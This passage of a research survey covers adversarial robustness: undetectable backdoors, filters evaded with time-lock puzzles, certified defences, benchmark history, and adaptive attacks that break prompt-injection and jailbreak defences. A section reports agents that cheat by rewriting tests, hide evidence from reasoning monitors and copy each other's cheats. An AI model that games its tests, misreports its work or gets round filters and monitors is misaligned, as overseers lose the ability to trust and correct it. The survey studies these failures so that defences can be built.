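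Human vision shows that a system can recognise objects robustly, but not that it can do so while matching the best models' scores on every benchmark. Tsipras and colleagues point out that people score lower than those models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile clues that people ignore. Human vision also doesn't show how much data a machine would need to become robust.

Geometry explains why a small error rate can be so dangerous. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) applies an isoperimetric inequality to pictures with random noise. Suppose a classifier mislabels 1% of the noisy copies of a picture, where the noise in each colour value has standard deviation σ. However the errors are arranged, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 2.33σ of a mislabelled copy. The noise has a typical length of 388σ in a 224 by 224 picture,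 so an attacker who knows where to look can turn any of these copies into an error with a change less than a hundredth as long.

*Adversarial Spheres* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion for an artificial task, telling two spheres apart when one lies inside the other. In that task, explaining why adversarial examples exist comes down to explaining why the classifier makes any errors at all. On this view, defence would still be possible under an impossibility theorem for real data, but only with a classifier that makes fewer ordinary errors.

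### Results from cryptography

Other theorems concern what a defender with limited computing power can detect. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm plants a backdoor and keeps a secret key, which lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested. The firm could then sell this service to applicants.

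The first version works for any model and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The altered model checks whether an input contains a valid signature and behaves differently from the original only if it does. If the signature scheme is secure, nobody with realistic computing power can find even one input on which the two models differ without the key. This hides the backdoor from people who can only test the model's answers, but someone who can inspect its workings may notice the added signature check.

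In the second version, even full access to the model and its training data does not help detect the tampering. The firm runs the agreed training method honestly and tampers only with the random numbers it starts from. Telling the result from a clean model would require solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are too hard to solve in practice. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer. Nobody has yet established whether it holds for the training methods behind large modern networks.

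If a training method always produced perfectly robust classifiers, and somebody could plant an undetectable backdoor in that method, they could produce a classifier that nobody could tell from a robust one, even though every input to it had an adversarial example. This does not rule out certified defences. If a buyer can compute from a model's weights a valid proof that no change to an input below a certain size alters the model's answer, then the model has no backdoor that a smaller change could trigger. The buyer cannot rely on tests alone, or on the maker's word that the training was robust.

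In some cases, the buyer can prevent a backdoor by supplying the random numbers used in training, or by demanding a cryptographic proof that the firm trained the model as agreed. Such proofs take considerably more computation than the training, and they do not help a buyer who relies on the firm's expertise to design the training. Further training by the buyer may not remove a backdoor, because the signature-based kind can be built to survive it.

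Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, applied cryptography to the filters that screen what users send to a chatbot. To keep running costs low, these filters usually do much less computation than the model they protect. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a message that is quick to seal but takes a set amount of computation to open. An attacker can hide a harmful request in a puzzle that looks like an innocent prompt and takes more computation to open than the filter can do, but not more than the model can. Assuming time-lock puzzles are secure, a filter that runs much faster than the model cannot tell such prompts from harmless ones.

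The theorem proves that some models cannot be protected in this way. The model in the proof searches for hidden puzzles and obeys what it finds. Ball and colleagues admit that this behaviour is contrived, but reply that flaws which first looked artificial have led to real attacks, such as the theft of more than $60 million through Ethereum contracts in 2016. The general worry is reasonable, since a strong model may understand a coded request that a weaker filter cannot read. But the theorem does not estimate how often this happens with real models, or how hard it is to arrange. It also does not cover a filter that uses as much computation as the model, or one with access to the model's internal activity.

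Screening the model's answers does not remove the difficulty in principle. Ball and colleagues proved that some harmful outputs would escape any efficient filter, even one that runs for longer than the model. Their proof defines harm so that recognising it requires solving a puzzle too hard for the filter. The result is most relevant where harm is hard to foresee, as with a long business plan that quietly disadvantages certain customers, and less relevant where any expert would recognise an answer as dangerous.

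### What defenders can prove

Some theorems favour defenders. The most widely applicable is in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). The method works with any classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. A small deliberate change to the picture has little effect on the vote because the noise is much larger.

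Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each colour value, $p_A$ the share of noisy copies that receive the winning label, and $p_B$ the share that receive the runner-up. No change with a length below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the result. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ is −1.28. With σ = 0.5 and a vote of 90% to 10%, the certified radius R is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64. A vote of 99% to 1% raises it to 1.16.

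To prove this, Cohen and colleagues worked out how the original classifier would have to divide the space of pictures for a given change to take the most votes from the winner. The worst arrangement is a flat boundary at right angles to the change. With two labels, the winner's share in this worst case is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-r/\sigma)$ after a change of length r, which stays above one half until r reaches R. The proof needs no assumptions about the classifier, so it works for networks of any size. Extending the guarantee beyond R would require more information about the classifier, because for any longer change some classifier with the same vote would fail.

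The table gives their results on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the system labels correctly with a certificate of at least the stated radius. The second column converts each radius into an equal change to all 150,528 colour values.

| Certified radius | Equal change to every value, in brightness steps out of 255 | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
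| 0.5 | 0.33 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.66 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 1.3 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 2.0 | 12% | 44% |

These guarantees are meaningful on a task with 1,000 labels, where random guessing would score 0.1%, but they cover only small changes. The attack on GoogLeNet changed every value by one brightness step, a change of length 1.52. A certificate of radius 1.0 does not cover that change, and only 19% of pictures qualify for one of radius 2.0.

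Smoothing also takes a lot of computation, because the system must estimate the true vote shares from samples. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, the system can certify a radius of about 2.46σ with 99.9% confidence. With 100,000 unanimous copies, the radius is still only 3.81σ. More noise would increase the radius, but it also makes the pictures harder to recognise, which is why accuracy on unattacked pictures falls to 44% in the last row.

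Smoothing may also neutralise a backdoor that nobody can detect. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that it can when the user knows roughly how large a change triggers the backdoor. But an attacker who knows how much noise the user will add can design a backdoor to withstand it.

The main alternative to smoothing is to build a network with a known Lipschitz constant L. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names these networks and smoothing as the two leading approaches for changes measured by length. If the top label's score exceeds the next highest by a margin M, the certified radius is M/(L√2). The guarantee is exact and requires only one run of the network. But the limit on L must hold throughout training, which for years kept most such networks to 32 million parameters or fewer.

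In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) enforced the limit with less computation and trained networks with 1 to 2 billion parameters. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius 1.0 was up to 8% higher than for earlier networks of this type, and it kept improving as the networks grew. The direction of this trend is consistent with Bubeck and Sellke's law, and the networks are still 5 to 100 times smaller than Bubeck and Sellke's rough estimate of what ImageNet requires.

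The highest recent figures need more caution. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 84.3% at radius 0.5 and 76.1% at radius 3.0, compared with 69.8% and 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. These radii limit the sum of the changes instead of their length, so they cannot be compared with the ImageNet table. A radius of 3.0 allows only a quarter of a brightness step per colour value if the attacker spreads the change evenly. The method also replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a simplified, locally linear version of the network, so its certificates are only as reliable as that simplification. Cohen and colleagues' theorem needs no such assumption.

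In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress that a certificate proves an answer is stable, not that it is correct. If a model is confidently wrong about a picture, the certificate guarantees that it will give the same wrong answer when the picture changes slightly.

This approach has also not carried over well to transformers, the networks behind today's chatbots. Their central component, attention, multiplies parts of the input by one another, so there is no fixed limit on how much its output can change per unit of change in the input. Researchers have designed substitutes with such a limit, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates as large as those of the older image networks. Even if one existed, its certificates would cover only small numerical changes, while someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot can rewrite the whole request.

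## Benchmarks followed over the years

Theorems show the limits of what a defence could achieve, but researchers need a test that stays the same for years to measure how much defences have improved. The longest record of results on such a test is for defences against small, bounded changes to images, the most precisely defined problem in the field.

The images come from CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs that each show something from one of ten categories, such as horses or trucks. An attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps, written ε = 8/255, and the classifier must still give the right label. An ordinary network in the record correctly labels 94.78% of the unaltered test pictures but 0% under attack.

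### Training against the worst change

Most of the best defences in the record use adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues had generated their training attacks with one quick calculation per picture. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Madry and colleagues treated the task as two nested problems:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\right]$$

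This is the worst-case formula that Carlini and colleagues give, with a "min" in front. θ is the network's parameters, δ is the change to the picture, and $\delta_i$ is the change to one colour value. The inner step (max) searches for the most damaging change, and the outer step (min) adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on the altered pictures. Training alternates between the two, so the network always trains on attacks against its current version.

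The inner step starts from a small random change. It works out, for each colour value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the error, and moves the value a short distance α in that direction. It then trims any change that has gone beyond ε and repeats:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y))\big)$$

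Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used the common setting of ten repetitions with α = 2/255, enough to move a colour value across the whole allowed range. They estimated that each training step takes nine times as much compute as a step of ordinary training.

The search does not always find the worst change, so the choice of test matters a great deal.

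### A common test

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, is a package of four attacks that anyone can run without adjusting settings. Two are improved versions of the search just described. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to a picture that alters its label. The fourth, Square, changes square patches of the picture and needs only the network's outputs. A picture counts towards robust accuracy only if the network labels it correctly under all four attacks.

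Testing against only one attack can badly overstate a network's robustness. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) ran AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, on a face-recognition network with MID, a defence meant to keep training data private. The network kept 88.8% accuracy against Square, 16.9% against FAB, 0.9% against each of the other two, and zero against all four together.

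RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests every entry with AutoAttack, using the same images and the same ε. It excludes defences that only disrupt the calculations an attacker relies on. Because AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, RobustBench also accepts results from stronger attacks and ranks each entry by the lowest accuracy anyone has found. A stronger attack reduced one 2021 entry's accuracy from 71.28% to 64.20%.

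These corrections have changed which method holds the record. MeanSparse, a 2024 method, adds an operation to an adversarially trained network. Under AutoAttack, it seemed to raise the best network's score from 73.71% to 75.28%, but a stronger attack lowered the figure to 73.10%, slightly below the score without MeanSparse. On another CIFAR-10 network, an apparent rise from 71.07% to 72.08% became a fall to 68.94%. Papers that rely on the uncorrected scores can therefore name the wrong leader. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), for example, still ranked MeanSparse first at 75.28%.

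### From 44% to 74%

The table shows the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by year of publication, after RobustBench's corrections.

| Year | Best robust accuracy so far | Ordinary accuracy of that network | Main source of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% | Madry and colleagues' adversarial training |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% | Extra unlabelled pictures |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% | Extra pictures and a larger network |
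| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% | Better ways of varying the training pictures |
| 2022 | No improvement | | |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% | 50 million synthetic pictures and a new network design |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 300 million synthetic pictures and a larger network |

Almost three-quarters of the improvement came in the first two years. The next four years added less than eight points, mostly through larger networks and more training images.

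By then, better training methods alone had mostly stopped raising scores. Among entries that used the same network design as Madry and colleagues, WideResNet-34-10, and no extra images, the best score rose from 44.04% in 2018 to 56.17% in 2020 and 58.04% in 2022. The entries from 2024 are slightly worse. In a similar comparison on a smaller network, *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports 50.09% for a 2020 method and 51.65% for its own new method.

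Data made a larger difference. One 2020 paper trained the same large network design twice and got 65.87% with extra pictures and 57.14% without them. This agrees with the theory of Schmidt and colleagues. Network size matters too. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) trained three networks with the same 100 million synthetic pictures, and the smallest reached 58.50% and the largest 66.10%.

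Accuracy without an attacker rose along with robustness over the six years, but robust networks still lag well behind the best ordinary ones. Bunzel found that the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models averaged 93.65% on this measure, while the best ordinary model scored 99.5%, so the robust models made about thirteen times as many errors. Some of the difference comes from the design of the networks. Across all the CIFAR-10 entries that Bunzel compared, accuracy averaged 12.0 points below the best ordinary model, but 7.6 points below ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

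Harder tasks leave more room for improvement. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels, RobustBench lists a best robust accuracy of 42.66%, with 75.22% on unaltered images.

### Can scale finish the job?

Bartoldson and colleagues, who hold the 2024 record, asked whether more computation could solve CIFAR-10. They trained networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality, and fitted formulas to the results. With perfect synthetic pictures, the simplest of these reduces to

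$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

where L is the error in training terms, N the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. A, B, α, β and E are constants that come from the fit (this α has nothing to do with the step size above). The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow. E never shrinks, so it represents the error that would remain with unlimited resources.

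The fit indicated that earlier record holders had made their networks too large for the amount of data. A network with 79 million parameters then beat the 267-million-parameter network from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) by about one percentage point, using the same amount of training computation. With more computation, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71%.

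In the paper's longer-term forecast, robust accuracy levels off near 90%, and reaching human performance takes roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. The paper's best network had needed a little over $10^{21}$, so the forecast extends the trend almost a billionfold beyond the data. That makes the exact figure unreliable, but even if it is a thousand times too high, the goal is out of practical reach for these methods.

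To find out why accuracy might stop at 90%, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 attacked test pictures that their best network got wrong. Three team members tried to label these pictures and averaged about 64% accuracy. If people labeled all the other pictures correctly, human accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, close to the forecast limit. Some of the altered pictures no longer showed the original object clearly, and some seemed to show a different one, so a horse might look like another animal to people as well as to the network.

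This qualifies the argument that uses human vision to counter the impossibility theorems. People are hard to fool with attacks aimed at ordinary networks, but attacks on a robust network often have to change features that people use too. At this image size, a change of 8 brightness steps can be enough to do that. The attacks were aimed at the network, so the 90.46% does not measure how well people would do against attacks aimed at them.

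Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the pictures as invalid and recalculated the scores without them. The network's robust accuracy rose to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. The correction could only raise the network's score, since they removed only pictures it had got wrong. A gap of 17 points remains, so invalid pictures explain only part of the problem. The size of that part is uncertain because there were only three human judges, all from the team that built the network.

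The record has not moved since. In April 2026, RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table had no entries from after 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked the Bartoldson network first in June. Large companies could easily afford a bigger attempt. By the rule of thumb that Bartoldson and colleagues used, training the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama language model took about $4\times10^{22}$ operations, up to 40 times as many as their record network needed. But a bigger attempt would probably gain only a few points on a task with no commercial value, and many researchers had moved on to chatbots. The lack of progress is therefore only weak evidence that 74% is close to a technical limit.

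FAR.AI ran a similar scaling study on language models, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. The attack success rate rose steadily as attackers used more computation, even against adversarially trained models. In every model tested, attackers gained more from extra computation than defenders did, although the trend suggested that defenders might eventually gain the advantage with larger models.

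### Changes with no attacker

Scores have risen further under distribution shift. The usual test for small images is CIFAR-10-C, which adds common corruptions such as noise, blur and fog to the CIFAR-10 test set. The ordinary network that scores 94.78% on clean images drops to 73.46% on corrupted ones. The best entries on RobustBench reach 92.78%, less than four points below their clean scores.

The two joint leaders, from 2021 and 2022, use fairly small networks and no extra pictures. Much of their success comes from training on many altered versions of each picture.

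It is hard to tell whether a network has learned to cope with damage in general or only with the damage in the test. One entry trained with random noise on half its pictures and scored 85.04% on CIFAR-10-C, which includes the same kind of noise. AugMix, a method from 2020, is better evidence of general robustness. It reached 89.09% by training on random mixtures of simple edits, even though its designers left out edits that resembled the test's.

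Adversarial training also helps with accidental damage, though less than methods aimed at it. A network trained to resist changes of 8/255 scored 82.82% on CIFAR-10-C, about nine points above the ordinary network. Its accuracy under attack was 66.56%, whereas AugMix was not designed to resist attacks. A few years of work almost closed the gap for random damage (average-case robustness), but the best network still misclassifies a quarter of the pictures when they are changed deliberately (worst-case robustness).

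For larger photographs, the main tests include ImageNet-C, which adds similar damage; ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions; and ObjectNet, which shows household objects at odd angles and in unusual places. The largest improvement came with CLIP, a model OpenAI trained in 2021 on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. CLIP matched a standard network's 76.2% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but it scored 72.3% on ObjectNet, where the standard network scored 32.6%.

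CLIP's training pictures were much more varied than ImageNet's, and some probably resembled the test pictures. A drawing of a dog in a test is less of a shift for a model trained on thousands of such drawings. CLIP's test results are useful to anyone whose own pictures resemble something on the web, but they are weaker evidence about situations the web does not cover.

*The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, from 2025, tried to separate the effects of data and size. It tested many image models on random alterations, covered areas, edited objects, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. On average, a tenfold increase in training data lowered the failure rate by about 3.2%, and a tenfold increase in model size lowered it by about 13.4%. Some models trained on carefully chosen pictures, such as Meta's DINOv2, did better than models trained on far larger but less selective collections. The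 choice of pictures evidently matters more than their number. This fits both explanations, since a well-chosen collection may teach more general features or may simply cover more of the test.

Training data can mislead models in more practical settings. A 2018 study of pneumonia detection, which Rogero (2026) describes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, found that models had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, because some hospitals had more pneumonia cases. The models did much worse on X-rays from unfamiliar hospitals. A model can have this problem even if it scores well on damaged ImageNet photographs. WILDS, a collection of tests published in 2021, checks for it by keeping all data from certain hospitals or other sources out of training.

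### Reward hacking in agents

Reward hacking was mostly hypothetical when it appeared on the 2016 list. Researchers can now measure it in agents, which may rewrite a test instead of fixing the program being tested.

The newest comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI testing company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking benchmark tests 20 models in 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one case, an agent had to free up space in a shared store and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. The table gives the average share of runs in which the agent cheated.

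| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Newer models often do better than earlier ones from the same developer. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, and every Gemini 4 model that Faisal mentions scored below 20%. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers cannot train on them, which makes it less likely that the low rates come from memorised tests. Small differences mean little, however, because the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

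The figures also depend heavily on the task. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The evaluation group METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode test. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, measured a cheating rate of zero for some models, but Rogero notes that models that don't cheat on the standard tasks may cheat on harder ones. An agent with a rate of 0.8% on Gray Swan's scenarios could therefore have a much higher rate on a task it cannot complete honestly.

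Telling an agent not to cheat has had limited effect. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes agents that altered tests or scoring code to raise their scores. In a METR experiment that Rogero reproduces, the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original instructions, 70% with instructions that forbade it, and 95% with instructions to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended.

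It is also unclear whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero cites two comparisons in which they generally did, each with an exception for one developer's models, and a third in which they cheated less. More capable models can find more elaborate ways to cheat, but they can also complete more tasks without needing to.

Developers have partial remedies, such as making tests harder to exploit or monitoring an agent's written reasoning for signs of cheating. But if they also penalise suspicious reasoning during training, the agent may learn to leave the evidence out and keep cheating. In another method, inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that exploiting the test is allowed, so that it does not learn to associate cheating with disobedience. Rogero counts this among the more successful remedies but says it has gaps.

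Cheating also makes other benchmarks less trustworthy, because a rising score may reflect better cheating. The software company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks. The reviewing model judged that the agent had looked up a known solution in 63% of the successful attempts. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) identified eight recurring flaws that let agents score highly without doing the task, and argued that designers should secure a benchmark against the agents it tests.

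### Outside the stated limits

A fixed benchmark shows trends well. When robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises from 44% to 74% against the same attacks, on the same images and with the same ε, defences have improved at that task. The improvement may not carry over to attackers who use other methods.

*Auto-ART* (2026) tested this on ten networks from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table. It measured the size of a change in several ways, such as by the largest change to any one colour value or by the overall length of the change. Taking the worst result across these measures gave an average gap of 23.5 points. The attackers could still make only small numerical changes, a limit that would not apply to someone like Gilmer and colleagues' pirate.

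Most reward-hacking tests run one agent at a time, so they also miss cheating that spreads between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models, and let the agents see one another's work. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Most also copied a cheat labelled "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

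## Published defences re-tested by adaptive attackers

Researchers who propose a defence usually test it themselves. Since 2017, other researchers have repeatedly re-tested published defences with new attacks designed for each one. In five such studies, the new attacks partly or completely defeated the defence in 50 of 52 tests.

### Detecting altered images

By 2017, nobody had found a reliable way to make networks label adversarial examples correctly, so several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from the first seven papers on detection. They considered an attacker who does not know the detector exists, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows how it works but has to develop the attack on a copy they built themselves.

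Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their inventors believed even against the attacker who did not know about them. Against the fully informed attacker, five added no protection, three added a little and two helped only on simple images such as handwritten digits.

One of these detectors was a digit classifier trained to put altered images in an extra, eleventh category. It caught 98.5% of altered digits when the attacker ignored it. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack on the classifier with its extra category, searching for changes that would make it output a wrong digit instead of the "altered" label. The attack succeeded every time, and the changes were on average only 10% larger than before.

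### Gradient masking

The usual attack on an image classifier follows the gradient, which measures how the error changes with each colour value. Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes the gradient useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples.

Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest of 16 levels before the network sees the picture. A very small change usually leaves the rounded picture unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show the attacker how to alter the picture. But a change of 8 brightness steps can still move many values to the next level, and the right combination of these moves can fool the network. An attacker can search for that combination by calculating the gradient as if there were no rounding, then testing the result on the full defence.

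In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference. All nine were claimed to withstand a fully informed attacker, and none had a mathematical proof. Seven depended on gradient masking. Some contained a step with no usable gradient, as in the rounding example. Others altered the picture or the network at random, which changed the gradient's direction each time, so the attackers averaged it over many random draws. Still others ran the picture through so many repeated steps that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control, and the attackers rewrote the calculation to avoid those steps.

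Six of the seven defences that masked gradients failed completely, and the seventh failed partly. Four of the seven had reported results on CIFAR-10 with pixel changes of about 8/255. Without added adversarial training, their accuracy under attack fell to between 0% and 9%. The two defences that did not mask gradients both used adversarial training. One of them, Madry and colleagues' network, kept 47% accuracy, close to its score on RobustBench.

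Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also listed five warning signs of gradient masking. Two are a weak attack outperforming a strong one, and an attack failing even when it is allowed to change the image without limit. Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs do not cover every case, so a defence can show none of them and still mask its gradients.

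### Defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimated that the share of new image defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then re-tested thirteen defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The inventors of almost all of them had tried adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues defeated all thirteen. Most gave no more protection than an ordinary network has.

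Many of the researchers who proposed these defences had reused an attack that broke some earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Others had made their attacks too complicated. Tramèr and colleagues' successful attacks were consistently simpler than the ones in the original papers and needed no new techniques.

One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, deliberately masked gradients, two years after Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had warned against doing so. Each layer of the network passes on only its largest outputs. A tiny change to the picture changes which outputs are largest, so the network's answers change abruptly and the gradient is no use for guiding an attack. An attacker can bypass such a defence with methods that need only the network's outputs.

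Several papers had claimed that their defence worked even better when combined with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues found that many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. If a defence hinders the attacks used in training, the network is trained on weak examples and does not learn to resist strong ones.

### Defences for language models

When attention moved to chatbots, many researchers went back to static tests, using jailbreaks or prompt injections that had worked on earlier models.

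*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) re-tested eight defences against prompt injection, using 100 test cases in which an agent reads text, such as an email or product review, that contains planted instructions. The researchers tuned a string of text for each defence and added it to the instructions. Against each defence, the attack then succeeded in more than half of the test cases. One detector caught 61% of the original attacks but only 1% of the tuned ones.

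Even without a defence, the original attacks had worked in only 9% of cases on an agent built from Meta's Llama 3, so tuning the attack affected the success rate far more than adding the defence did. But both agents in the study used small models, and the attackers had full access to the models and defences, which users of a commercial chatbot do not have.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, covered more ground and mostly used attacks that need less access. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, re-tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. All their attacks followed the same loop:

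1. Propose one or more candidate attacks.
2. Score them by trying them on the defended model.
3. Select the most promising.
4. Update the method for proposing attacks, and start again.

Four kinds of attacker went through this loop. The first was a gradient-based program that used calculations inside the model to adjust the text piece by piece. Nasr and colleagues found this method unreliable on language models and used it against only one defence. The second was a language model that wrote attacks and was trained further on its scores through reinforcement learning. The third was a search program that kept a pool of earlier attempts and had a language model rewrite the better ones. The fourth kind was people.

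The reinforcement-learning attack on a defence called Data Sentinel shows why iteration matters. The attacker's first prompts were simple, and all of them failed. Midway through training it produced a few that partly worked, then quickly refined them into one that exploited the details of the defence. A static test resembles the early, unsuccessful part of this process.

The table gives the share of attacked tasks in which the best automated attack succeeded, for eight of the twelve defences.

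| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised instruction to refuse harm | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore planted instructions | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains an agent's model to ignore planted instructions | 96% |
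| PromptGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 95% |

The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time. The adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time on tasks from the same benchmark. Against MELON, it succeeded in 76% of tasks even when the attacker did not know how the defence worked, and in 95% when the attacker did.

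For the human attacks, Nasr and colleagues ran an online contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants wrote text for an agent to come across during its work, watched its reasoning and actions, and tried again. Shorter attacks earned more points. The contestants beat every challenge. In a subset of scenarios that allowed a direct comparison, they collectively succeeded in 100%, while the search program succeeded in 69%. This compares hundreds of people with one program, so it does not show that a typical contestant did better than the program.

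*Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li presented at ICML in 2026, measures how much an attacker gains from several rounds. Language models attack other language models in 21 scenarios. The attacker reads each reply and changes its approach, while the defender starts afresh each round. In the first round alone, 0% to 1% of attacks succeeded, compared with 8.3% to 19.0% over 15 rounds.

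Some of this increase comes from trying more often. Fifteen independent tries with a 1% chance each have a 14% chance of at least one success, even if the attacker learns nothing from earlier ones. The choice of attacker also mattered. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, so a test with a single attacker can miss more than half of them. A model with a low overall attack success rate can also have a serious weakness in a particular scenario. Attacks succeeded at similar overall rates against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one scenario the rate was 60% against Claude and 7% against GPT-5.4.

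### Go programs

The board game Go is a useful test of whether these failures happen because models are not yet good enough at their tasks, since the best Go programs play far better than any human. An attacker can make only legal moves, and playing well does not conflict with being hard to trick.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a leading open-source Go program. The opponent was not good at Go. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captured the ring, a danger KataGo failed to recognise. The trick also worked on other strong programs, and human experts could learn it and win without a computer's help.

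KataGo's developer began to include such positions in the program's training, and the improved version reliably beat the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers against it. One used a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, and won 91% of games against the December 2023 version. Training this attacker took 6% of the computation that had gone into KataGo. The developer added the new attacks to the training as well, but another attacker with a variant of the ring trick won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. (It needs only about 64 to play at a superhuman level.)

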